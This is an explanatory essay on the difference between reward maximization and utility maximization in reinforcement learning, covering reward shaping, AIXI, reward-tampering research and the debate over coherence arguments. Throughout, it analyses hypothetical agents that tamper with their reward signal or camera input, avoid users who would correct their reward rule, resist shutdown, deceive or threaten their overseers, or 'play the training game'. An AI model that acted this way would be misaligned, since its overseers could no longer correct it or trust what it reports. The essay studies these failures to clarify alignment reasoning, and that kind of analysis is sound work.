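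Another of their examples involves a situation the agent never reaches. Suppose engineers want a robot that stays in the kitchen but would vacuum the hall if it got there. A second robot also stays in the kitchen but would flood the hall. The two robots' histories are identical, so any reward function gives them the same return. Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis, since they define goals over histories and these histories don't differ, but it is a limitation for a designer. It is also why the cleaner and the button-presser earned the same return while the cover was on the reward button.

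### Goals that have no utility function either

Some goals that a reward cannot express also violate the older axioms, so a utility function over histories cannot express them either. Suppose the engineers want the robot to clean as much as possible while breaking no more than half a vase a day on average. A careful routine cleans one room a day and breaks nothing. A rough one cleans three rooms and breaks a vase, so the engineers rank it lower. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot works at all. The careful routine then averages half a room a day, while the rough one averages one and a half rooms and half a vase. The engineers now prefer the rough routine because it is within the limit. This violates independence, which says that mixing both options with the same alternative cannot reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can also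 violate continuity.

Continuity also fails if a designer puts safety strictly first, so that no amount of extra cleaning makes up for any added chance of injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for ranked objectives of this kind. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan 2024) raises a concern about completeness. Someone may have no view about how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast, or justice with happiness, but a reward function requires a comparison.

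An agent's attitude to risk can make its best choice depend on rewards it has already received. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. It scores each strategy by the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total. Always taking the 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of what it first received always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, but the agent has to remember the first reward to do this. Bowling and colleagues note that this preference violates the fifth axiom, and that adding the earlier reward to the description of the situation fixes the problem.

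This doesn't show that people or machines with such goals are irrational, but it does show that a designer who writes down a scalar reward has accepted all five axioms, perhaps without noticing.

### Many rewards for the same preferences

If a suitable reward function exists, there are many others. Suppose the robot goes from its dock to the doorway for a reward of 0, then cleans the room for a reward of 1, ending the episode. With a discount of 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

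Now give each place a number, called its *potential*: 0 for the dock, 5 for the doorway and 0 for the end of the episode. For each step, add the discounted potential of the place the robot enters and subtract the potential of the place it leaves. The rewards change as follows:

- Dock to doorway: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- Doorway to clean room: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

The new return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. If the doorway had a potential of −5 instead, the rewards would be −4.5 and 6, and the return would still be 0.9. The reward for a single step therefore does not measure how good the step is, since the step to the doorway can earn 0, 4.5 or −4.5, and cleaning the room can carry a penalty, without any change in how good the path is.

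Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this technique, *potential-based shaping*, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They proved that it never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other way of adding rewards for moves between states may change them unless we know more about the environment. Utility theory already allowed a change of scale, but shaping is another permitted change, which is possible only because rewards come in steps.

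The proof rests on a cancellation. Every place along the way enters the return twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. After T steps, only the two ends are left, as the formula in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes plain:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

Here G is the old return, G′ is the new one and Φ is the potential. Every policy starts from the same place, so the last term is the same for all of them. The middle term approaches 0 over an endless run if the potentials are bounded, and designers set it to 0 when an episode ends.

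Designers use shaping because rewards both define the task and help the learner find out how to do it. A robot that gets no points until the room is clean may wander for a long time before it earns one. But extra rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the engineers give the robot 4.5 points each time it enters the doorway and deduct nothing when it leaves. Going in and cleaning returns 4.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.4. Driving back and forth between dock and doorway forever yields about 23.7, so the best policy never cleans anything. With proper shaping, the robot loses 5 points on the trip back to the dock, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the loop earns nothing.

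*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that proper shaping can give a positive reward at every step of a loop. If every place in an endless task has a potential of −10, every step earns a bonus of 1. These bonuses add up to 10 for every policy, so looping gives no advantage. But if the robot can end the episode, and the designer adds 1 to every reward without the large final bonus that shaping requires, cleaning the room is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and driving around forever is worth 10. By contrast, adding 1 to the utility of every history never changes a choice.

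Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made these observations exact in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the return as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and ask when two reward functions produce the same preferences among all lotteries over histories. They do so exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of multiplying by a positive number, shaping with a potential that has the same value at every possible starting point, and changing the rewards for steps the agent can never reach.

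Behavior does not determine the reward for each step, just as it does not determine the marginal utilities of Hicks's apples and pears. Some of the differences it leaves open matter when a reward function inferred from behavior is used in a new environment. Suppose a robot's step leads to a dry floor or a wet one with equal probability. A reward of 1 either way has the same average as a reward of 2 for dry and 0 for wet, so the same actions are best under both rules. If the robot moves to a building where the floor nearly always ends up wet, the first rule still gives 1 but the second gives an average near 0, so the best actions can differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from behavior in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment works differently.

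### Replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard idealized reward maximizer. It considers a vast range of programs that could be generating its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study how a perfectly general reward maximizer would behave.

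In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to general utility functions. They replace the sum of rewards in AIXI's definition with a function *u* that assigns a value to whole histories of actions and observations, so the observations no longer need to include a reward.

Wyeth and Hutter had several motives for considering agents with other goals. As Hutter first defined it, AIXI can represent only agents that maximize an external reward signal, and decision theorists are interested in many others. Wyeth and Hutter also cite an argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that such an agent would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Wyeth and Hutter therefore want a class of agents whose final goals a user can specify. Finally, Hutter chose reward because reinforcement learning looked promising,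 but developers now train frontier models mostly by having them predict the next token of text, and reinforcement learning plays an important but secondary role.

The extension raises problems that were hidden when AIXI used rewards. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output partway through, so a history may end early, which theorists often interpret as the agent's death. With rewards, the obvious score for such a history is the rewards received so far. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can take 1 point per step safely, or 2 points per step with a 50% chance each time that the history ends before it gets them. If the first step has a weight of 1/2 and each later step has half the weight of the one before, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3.

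A general utility function has no such default, and Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified reading missing output as death. Wyeth and Hutter explore an alternative that treats missing output as ignorance and assumes the worst continuation. If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation has no further reward. They can differ for other goals. Suppose a history has a utility of 0 if a vase breaks in the first hundred steps and 1 otherwise, and the output stops at step ten with the vase whole. If the agent has died, the designer may well score the history as 1, but the pessimistic reading gives it 0 because the vase could still break.

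Some utility functions also leave the agent with no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* yields 1 − 1/t. Pressing it at step 10 yields 0.9 and at step 100 yields 0.99, so pressing later is always better, but an agent that never presses it gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring *u* to be continuous, which roughly means that events make less and less difference the further they are in the future.

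Similar proposals had circulated for years, and Daniel Dewey had criticized reward-driven agents in 2011. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, described AIXI as an agent that tries to raise bars on a screen without connecting them to anything in the world. If the bars rise whenever Bob presses a button, a clever enough AIXI can threaten or deceive Bob, or have someone else take his place. Heinisch proposed using a utility function over histories instead. She judged this safer than reward but strictly harder, because the designer has to write down the whole utility function in advance, whereas rewards can be given as the agent goes along.

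One commenter replied that the agent would still have only its senses to tell real success from apparent success. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, made the same objection. If utility depends on what the agent observes, the agent can hack its inputs to observe only good things. Mennen proposed defining utility over the external world instead. The objection also applies to Wyeth and Hutter's agents, since their histories consist of actions and observations. A cleaning robot that values clean-looking images could still use the trick with the photograph. Because the history includes the robot's actions, a designer could withhold credit after any action that blocks the camera, but this would only prevent the tricks that the designer thought of.

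### Maximizing the rule and maximizing the signal

Return is equivalent to a kind of utility, but this does not settle whether the agent adds up the numbers that the designer's rule assigns or the numbers it actually receives. The two can differ, as in the reward button example, and rewiring the circuit would increase the difference. As before, the discount is 0.9 and the episode ends with the first reward.

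| Plan | Return under the designer's rule | Return in the received signal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room in three steps | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Press the reward button at once | 0 | 1 |
| Rewire the button to pay 100, then press it | 0 | 90 |

The middle and last columns are both utility functions over what happens, and expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An agent that maximizes the middle column has a preference about the world, at least if the rule concerns the room itself, while one that maximizes the last column pursues reward.

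Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) state the difference formally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for situation S under the rule Θ. A standard reinforcement learning agent, as they define it, maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the rule in force when each future situation arrives. They propose that the agent instead maximize the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring the future situations it predicts by Θₖ, the rule in force when it chooses. They describe this as a change of utility function.

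They illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the rule in force at the start mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the rule, and stepping on certain tiles flips it. The ideal behavior depends on what the agent maximizes:

- An agent that maximizes the received signal flips the tile for diamonds, so that both objects pay, and then collects both.
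- An agent that scores the future by the current rule, and foresees that a new rule would change its later choices, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores the future by the current rule, but plans as if that rule would always guide it, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. The user ends up correcting it, and it collects diamonds.

Even an agent that can't change its reward function may be able to tamper with the function's input. If the engineers' program scores camera images, the agent can get a high score by putting a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering, with its own solutions. Maximizing a reward function amounts to preferring a clean room only if the function scores the state of the room itself.

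So "it maximizes its reward function" can describe agents with opposite incentives about changing the rule that computes their reward. An agent that maximizes the reward signal has a reason to rewrite the rule. An agent that maximizes reward as the current rule computes it, and plans for its own later choices, has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting the rule, including engineers who have noticed that it rewards the wrong thing.

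## Where have writers on AI risk run the two together?

A writer can confuse utility maximization with reward maximization by treating the reward an agent receives as its preferences about the world, or by assuming that if training raises some quantity, the trained system must be trying to raise it too. Some careful writers on AI risk avoided the first mistake but made the second.

### Utility as a sum of rewards

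The clearest early example is AIXI. In his 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter wrote that nearly every known facet of intelligence amounts to "maximizing some utility function". He said that animals and humans aim to survive and spread, and that AI systems should aim to be useful to humans. Because designers usually know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance, he split the system's input into ordinary observations and a "credit", a number that the environment provides from time to time. The system's task is to maximize its utility, "defined as the sum of future credits".

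Being useful to people is a goal about the world, while a sum of credits depends on what arrives at one of the system's inputs. The two agree only if whoever assigns the credits gives them for usefulness and nobody, including the system, interferes with the delivery. But Hutter had a good reason to substitute credits for usefulness, because he wanted a single agent that could take on any problem, from predicting a sequence to playing chess or finding a salesman's shortest route. Users can give credits for winning at chess or for finding short routes without changing the agent.

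Hutter was right about AIXI, which is designed to pursue reward. But it would be a mistake to generalize from AIXI to every system trained with reward.

Other formal work also treats utility maximization as reward maximization. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, describes a robot whose goal is to maximize its future success or "utility", which depends on a reward input over the rest of its lifetime. This gives the robot a reason to live longer. If it earns 1 point per step and has ten steps left, its utility is 10. If it can use one of those steps for a repair that earns no reward but adds ten more steps, its utility rises to 19. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI rational "in the sense of trying to maximize its future long-term reward". For an economist, a rational agent maximizes whatever function represents its preferences, and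 those preferences need not involve reward.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) starts with an agent that has a utility function over histories, and obtains Hutter's agent by setting the utility of a history equal to its latest reward. Reward maximization is then one of many possible choices of utility function. Wyeth and Hutter mention another, Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore to find surprise for its own sake and need no reward.

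### A chess robot and its register

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would resist being switched off and try to gather resources. His example was a robot built to play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he borrows the utility function from economics, where it "describes the desirability of different outcomes". He says an agent whose preferences don't fit such a function can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove such flaws from itself until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory.

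Reward plays almost no part in Omohundro's argument. He calls any system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal through its actions, and he thinks it makes no difference whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His argument therefore covers systems trained with rewards, but only because he expects them to have goals of some kind.

Omohundro also distinguished a signal from what it stands for. A register in the chess robot counts the games it has won. If the robot's utility function is "make this register as big as possible", it can increment the register without playing chess. He compared this to the rat pressing its lever. He said designers can avoid the problem by writing the utility function in terms of what they "actually want to happen in the world". Both robots have a reason to avoid being switched off, since a robot without power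 can neither win games nor increment a register.

The abstract of the underlying paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), makes a similar distinction. It predicts that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems" from corruption. A robot that prefers winning at chess needs an accurate register, much as a driver needs an accurate fuel gauge, whereas a register stuck at its maximum would be ideal for a robot that prefers a high register.

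### Reward as the learner's goal

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a self-improving AI whose goals differ from ours could be disastrous, and that human values are too complex to specify easily. They meant a future AI with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs". In a footnote, they set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". They wrote that such an agent might wirehead, citing Dewey as well as Ring and Orseau, and that it may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

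Muehlhauser and Helm apply the same distinction to intelligence in another footnote. The AI researcher Shane Legg had measured intelligence by an agent's expected performance on arbitrary reinforcement learning problems. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted a broader measure that included goals about the world, which they said reinforcement learners could not have, again citing Dewey as well as Ring and Orseau.

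These footnotes separate reward from preferences about the world as clearly as anything written at the time. But the phrase "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward" is true of AIXI and doubtful for a trained policy. Of the four cleaning robots, the cleaner learned from rewards and still prefers a clean room. So the claim that reinforcement learners can't have goals about the world is true only if "reinforcement learner" means an agent that plans to get reward.

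Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine whose goal is to maximize reward signals in general. It might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its own signal set as high as possible. This machine has a preference about the world that concerns reward, and it could satisfy it without receiving any reward itself.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats the two terms as synonyms, writing of preserving machines' "reward functions (aka utility functions)". The dangers he groups together apply to different kinds of agent. A machine that simulates the pressing of its own reward button is pursuing the reward signal. In what he calls an ontological crisis, a machine updates its model of the world and its goal no longer fits. This is mainly a problem for agents with preferences about the world, since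 a reward signal remains a number whatever the machine comes to believe about physics.

He took two cases from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries and revise its own rules. Lenat sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Eurisko had shut itself down. It had begun to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it avoided errors by doing nothing. On another occasion, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them. In the first case Eurisko changed its standard of success, while in the second a rule falsified the record of which rules had met the standard. Calling the whole arrangement a "reward function" or a "utility function" blurs this difference.

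Yampolskiy also describes a machine that might kill people to secure its reward channel. He writes that "the system does exactly what it was programmed to do, it maximises expected reward". This would be accurate for a physical version of AIXI, but not for every policy that engineers train. He does distinguish utility from reward later in the same part of the article, where he predicts that agents whose utility functions encode values for states of the real world will resist wireheading better.

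*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) opens by stating that "the goal of an RL [reinforcement learning] agent is to optimise a reward signal". It then defines two agents, each of which chooses a single action *a*. B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to situation *s*, and B(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward *r* there.

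- The reinforcement learning agent maximizes Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.
- The utility agent maximizes Σ B(s | a) × u(s).

The reward does not appear in the utility agent's formula, so that agent gains nothing by faking it. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the utility agent tries to reach a winning board, while the reinforcement learning agent would rather make its sensors report a win. They compare the two to people offered Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant delusions and leaves its occupant useless to the real world, and which only the reinforcement learning agent would enter.

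This is the same case as Omohundro's chess robot, but the labels differ. Omohundro described the robot that inflates its register as a utility maximizer with a badly chosen utility function, while Everitt and Hutter reserve "utility agent" for the robot whose goal concerns the board. Both robots have utility functions by von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, so Omohundro's wording fits decision theory better. But Everitt and Hutter define their terms, so their wording need not mislead readers.

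Their own proposal uses reward as evidence about utility. Someone has to write down *u* for a utility maximizer, which is hard for a goal like making people happy, whereas anyone can hand out rewards. Their agent therefore starts with several candidate utility functions and learns from rewards which is right.

This alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose a robot is 90% confident that its user values only clean rooms, and 10% confident that the user would be equally satisfied with a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera. Cleaning works 80% of the time, while the photograph is certain to trigger a reward of 1. The robot foresees that getting this reward would lead it to conclude that the photograph satisfies the user, so it values the photograph at 1 and cleaning at 0.8. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint such an agent values every action exactly as a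 plain reward maximizer does.

They require the probability of each reward to match what the agent's beliefs about the user imply. The robot is certain that the photograph would bring a reward, but its beliefs about the user imply only a 10% chance that the photograph deserves one. These probabilities don't match, so the robot may not use the photograph, and it cleans instead. A reward can serve as a goal or as evidence about a goal, depending on how the designers build the agent.

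Still, the opening statement about "an RL agent" is true by definition only of an agent that calculates the expected reward of each action. A policy produced by training may not do this.

### What the training process is after and what the system is after

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that studies of superintelligence had borrowed too much from theories of human choice. He observes that the picture of AI as a rational, utility-directed agent began as "an idealized model of human decision makers". His fifth section argues that rational-agent models treat intelligence in implicitly human terms. His sixth argues that a system of AI services is not equivalent to an agent that maximizes utility, even if every component is rational. For example, a translation program and a chip-design program may each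 do well by its own standard without the pair maximizing any single measure.

In his eighteenth section, Drexler separates the reinforcement learning system, which does the training, from the agents it produces and from the developers who build it. He says that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards, and that rewards "are not, in general, treated as increments in utility".

Drexler discusses a system trained on many tasks. Suppose it learns a table-tennis game worth at most 21 points and a shooting game worth thousands. If we added up the scores and called the sum its utility, we would conclude that it cares a hundred times more about shooting. But the engineers could multiply the table-tennis score by 100 without changing the best way to play either game, and the system never has to choose between them. The scores guide training within each game, and their sum doesn't measure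 what the system values. Drexler adds that developers can pool the experience of many copies of a system, which makes it unclear whose reward a given reward is. The same section warns that such systems remain potentially dangerous.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for", if it optimizes for anything. Human designers have optimized a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself searches for nothing. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by some internal standard, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and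 the standard is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats reward as an objective, but one that belongs to the training process. It calls this the base objective and says that the system's output no longer depends on it once training is finished. In one example, an agent is trained to get through mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so the rule "1 point for reaching something red" fits the training data equally well.

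Mikulik, one of the five co-authors, developed the example in *Utility ≠ Reward*. After training, engineers freeze the policy and put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects in other places. The agent may still find the doors, it may twitch or walk into walls, or it may skilfully go to the red objects and ignore the doors. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects can have received the same rewards in training, so the difference between their goals lies in their policies. The agent that seeks red objects is the worrying one because it skilfully pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

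Mikulik compares this to evolution, which selected humans for replication. If people cared about replication itself, he writes, far more of them would donate sperm or eggs. He calls the trained system's goal its "utility" but does not suggest that trained agents must be expected utility maximizers. He adds that even if someone proved an objective was safe to optimize and used it as the reward, developers would still have to find a way to get that objective into the policy.

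A policy makes each decision without access to the reward, and Mikulik's essay infers that the reward function can't be its objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This inference goes too far. A sailor can head for an island that is still below the horizon, and a policy that had learned which events bring reward could likewise aim at those events, as the button-presser does. The argument establishes that reward does not automatically become the policy's goal, but it doesn't rule out that some policies learn to pursue it.

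### How more recent writers use the words

Some writers still openly use "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably. They argue that, for a finite set of states, one can write a reward function to match any ranking and vice versa. This does little harm in discussions of a planner that scores imagined futures by a built-in rule, because those discussions don't involve a received reward signal.

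Running the two together does more harm when the planner's scoring rule is learned. Suppose a robot has a model that predicts reward from camera images, and it looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward. It might consider painting the lens white. The model has never seen such an image and predicts a reward of 7, although the plan would earn 0. A robot that carried out this plan would be exploiting an error in its own estimate, and would maximize neither the reward it receives nor the cleanliness of the room. A writer who used one word for predicted reward, received reward and cleanliness would find this hard to explain.

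"Reward" has also become a common word for human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes a widespread view that people act to satisfy preferences "which can be represented as a utility or reward function". The function here is an observer's summary of what someone wants, not a signal. The main risk in equating the two is missing cases like the earlier diner who wants variety, whose preferences have a utility function but no standard reward function over single meals.

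The best-known recent case for extreme risk does not rely on agents that pursue reward. It is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website, the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers what AIs will want and why an AI trained to be helpful might want the wrong things. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that finds this concern less worrying than Yudkowsky does, restates it as a fear of inhuman drives that "happen to lead to highly-rewarded behavior in training". On this view, reward selects the system but does not become its goal. The objection that trained systems don't pursue reward therefore does not undermine the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares already expect the systems to have other goals.

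Other recent writers treat reward-seeking as a serious hypothesis and try to define it precisely. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that people have not defined the category carefully enough. A classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode. Another AI might want each of its actions to be reinforced, and another might want its developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Reward and reinforcement can diverge because many training algorithms compare each reward with what the system usually gets. If it usually gets 6 points, an action that gets 5 still brings reward, but training makes that action less likely in future.

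### An inference that changes meaning halfway

The mistake that people worry about can be set out in three steps:

1. Training maximizes reward.
2. Agents that maximize reward seek power, because power helps them get more of it.
3. So the trained system will seek power.

In step 1, training produces the policy, and the training algorithm "maximizes" reward in the sense that it adjusts the policy so that the return tends to rise. Step 2 is about how an agent chooses. The agent compares the available actions, including ones it never tried in training, by the reward they would bring, and takes the best. Only an agent that chooses this way has a reason, for example, to stop engineers from cutting the reward wire.

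The same argument fails in an ordinary case. Suppose a basketball coach picks the tallest applicants every year, so the selection maximizes height. People who want to maximize their measured height wear thick soles. It doesn't follow that the players wear thick soles, because they may be tall without caring about their height.

A more technical version of the inference uses the theorems about reward functions. The argument is that any reward function determines a utility function over histories, that agents maximizing expected utility tend to seek power, and that a system trained on a reward function will therefore seek power. The first premise is correct, but that utility function comes from the designer's reward function, and it doesn't follow mathematically that the trained policy has the same one.

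One way to repair the argument is to add the premise that the trained policy chooses its actions because they bring reward. The conclusion then follows if step 2 holds for an agent with the policy's abilities and time horizon. An agent that cares only about the next ten seconds of reward, for example, may have little use for power. Another way is to drop reward from the argument and claim that the trained system will have some goal that power would help it achieve, which is closer to what Omohundro argued and what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

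The added premise needs support, and some writers have argued for it. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to a scenario in which an AI takes over, argues that a powerful model would "play the training game", that is, do whatever earns reward, even against its trainers' wishes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a neural network step by step toward policies that score well. On this argument, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play along is claiming to know of "a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal". Researchers could support such a claim by predicting quirks in advance, for instance that a model will seek out purple objects because that goal is more natural for gradient descent to find. The argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on confusing two senses of "maximize".

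### How common was the mistake?

In 2022 Turner argued that reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent optimizes, and that few researchers had fully absorbed this. He concluded that a lot of existing reasoning about AI trained with rewards was suspect until rechecked.

Several researchers replied that Turner was overstating the problem. Some who had worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization* said that the 2019 paper already contained the point, and that its account of deceptive AI would make no sense without it. Another critic thought that far fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. The critic said that "the agent maximizes reward" is usually shorthand for what the learning algorithm does, much as biologists speak of evolution optimizing for fitness. The critic argued that the biologists aren't wrong to say this,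 though it is important to see that humans don't aim at fitness. To prevent confusion, the critic suggested speaking of the algorithm's target or the policy's target, and never of "the agent's" target.

Turner withdrew part of his criticism of a well-known paper on the power of reward to produce intelligence because he had misread it, and he acknowledged that Mikulik's essay was more careful than he had remembered. But he maintained his main criticism, reporting that a senior researcher had made the mistake when asked to predict the result of a particular training run, and had admitted it. He also objected to calling reward an "objective", since its role in training is to determine which behavior gets strengthened. His critics replied that a selection criterion can be called an objective, and that this part of the dispute was about terminology. Another researcher took a middle position, saying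 that the people they talked to understood the point well enough but had not applied it to the rest of their thinking about alignment.

The published record lets us check some of this.

| Source | Reward kept apart from preferences about the world? | Training signal kept apart from the trained system's aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter, 2000 | No; he defines utility as a sum of credits | Does not arise, since AIXI plans for credit by design |
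| Omohundro, 2008 | Yes, in the register example | Not discussed |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | Yes | No |
| Yampolskiy, 2014 | Treats the terms as synonyms, then distinguishes the agents | No |
| Everitt and Hutter, 2016 | Yes | Not for trained policies |
| Drexler, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Not their subject | Yes |

The critics are right that the distinction was in print before 2022 and that the phrase "maximizes reward" was often harmless. The phrase is literally true of the agents that Hutter and Everitt define by formula.

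The shorthand defence doesn't work for Muehlhauser and Helm, because they drew conclusions about the reinforcement learning agents of their day from the goal they attributed to those agents. This supports Turner's complaint, since they made the slip while writing carefully about wireheading, where it matters most. But they concluded that such agents might never become superintelligent, so the slip did not lead to step 3. Yampolskiy's machine that kills to protect its reward comes closer to step 3, but he assumed that the agent was after reward and didn't infer this from a training process.

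Loose wording was common in these seven publications, but none of them sets out the three-step inference. The sample is small, though, and Turner's complaint was largely about how people reason when they predict what a training run will produce, and publications are poor evidence of that. One of the critics predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would answer sensibly if asked separately about the algorithm's target and the policy's target. A survey asking those two questions would be better evidence than a count of phrases.

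## Does acting coherently make an agent goal-directed?

One well-known argument about AI risk holds that an agent with incoherent preferences can be led to give up things it values and get nothing in return. A very capable agent wouldn't let this happen, the argument goes, so it will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and Yudkowsky did so in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The argument doesn't mention reward, and if it worked, it would apply to every advanced AI, however its developers trained it.

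### Trading in a circle

AI Impacts illustrates the argument with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers. The agent starts with an apple and a dollar.

1. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a cent. The agent accepts and has 99 cents.
2. The trader offers a pear for the quince and a cent. The agent accepts and has 98 cents.
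3. The trader offers the apple for the pear and a cent. The agent accepts and has 97 cents.

The agent now has the same fruit it started with and three cents less. It wanted every trade, but by its own standards it is worse off than if it had refused them all, because it could have spent the three cents on fruit. After 33 rounds it has one cent left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utility function over the three fruits fits this agent, because the function would have to give the apple a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

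An agent that violates independence can also lose money. Suppose a robot shares the engineers' limit of half a broken vase a day. It prefers the careful routine to the rough one, but reverses that preference when a coin toss will decide whether it works at all. Before the toss, it pays a cent to switch its plan from careful to rough. If it then has to work, it pays another cent to switch back, and has spent two cents to carry out its original plan. If it stays home, it has spent a cent on a plan it never used. An agent that foresees the second switch can refuse the first, so a convincing money pump has to be more elaborate.

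In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid any risk of disaster, however small. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

If humans could spot an exploitable mistake in a superintelligent agent's choices, the agent could presumably spot it too, and would correct it if that were worth the trouble. So we should expect such an agent to look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people also believe that expected utility maximizers are dangerous.

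### A utility function for any behavior

The triviality objection is that any agent can be described as an expected utility maximizer. The habit robot's utility function gave 1 for following its routine at every step and 0 otherwise. The same construction works for any policy that picks one action in each situation, however pointless the actions are. An agent that follows the policy always gets a utility of 1, the maximum, and a policy with any chance of deviating has a lower expected utility. If an agent acts at random, a utility function that assigns the same value to every history makes whatever it does optimal.

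Katja Grace notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Daniel Dewey gave a version of this construction in 2011, and that section 6.4 of Drexler's report makes a related argument. The best-known statement is Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018).

Shah's version gives 1 point at every step for the action the policy would take. A commenter pointed out that a policy may not maximize this score if it ends the episode early. Suppose a robot's policy is to drive straight into a stairwell, which ends the episode after one step and earns 1 point. If the robot swerved once and then followed its policy for nine more steps, it would lose the first point but earn nine others. A single all-or-nothing score for the whole history avoids this problem.

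The construction works for the fruit trader too, because some utility function assigns 1 to the history with exactly those swaps. People do have preferences about whole sequences of events, though using them this way may sound like cheating. In Grace's example, someone pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped the traveller for money, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back.

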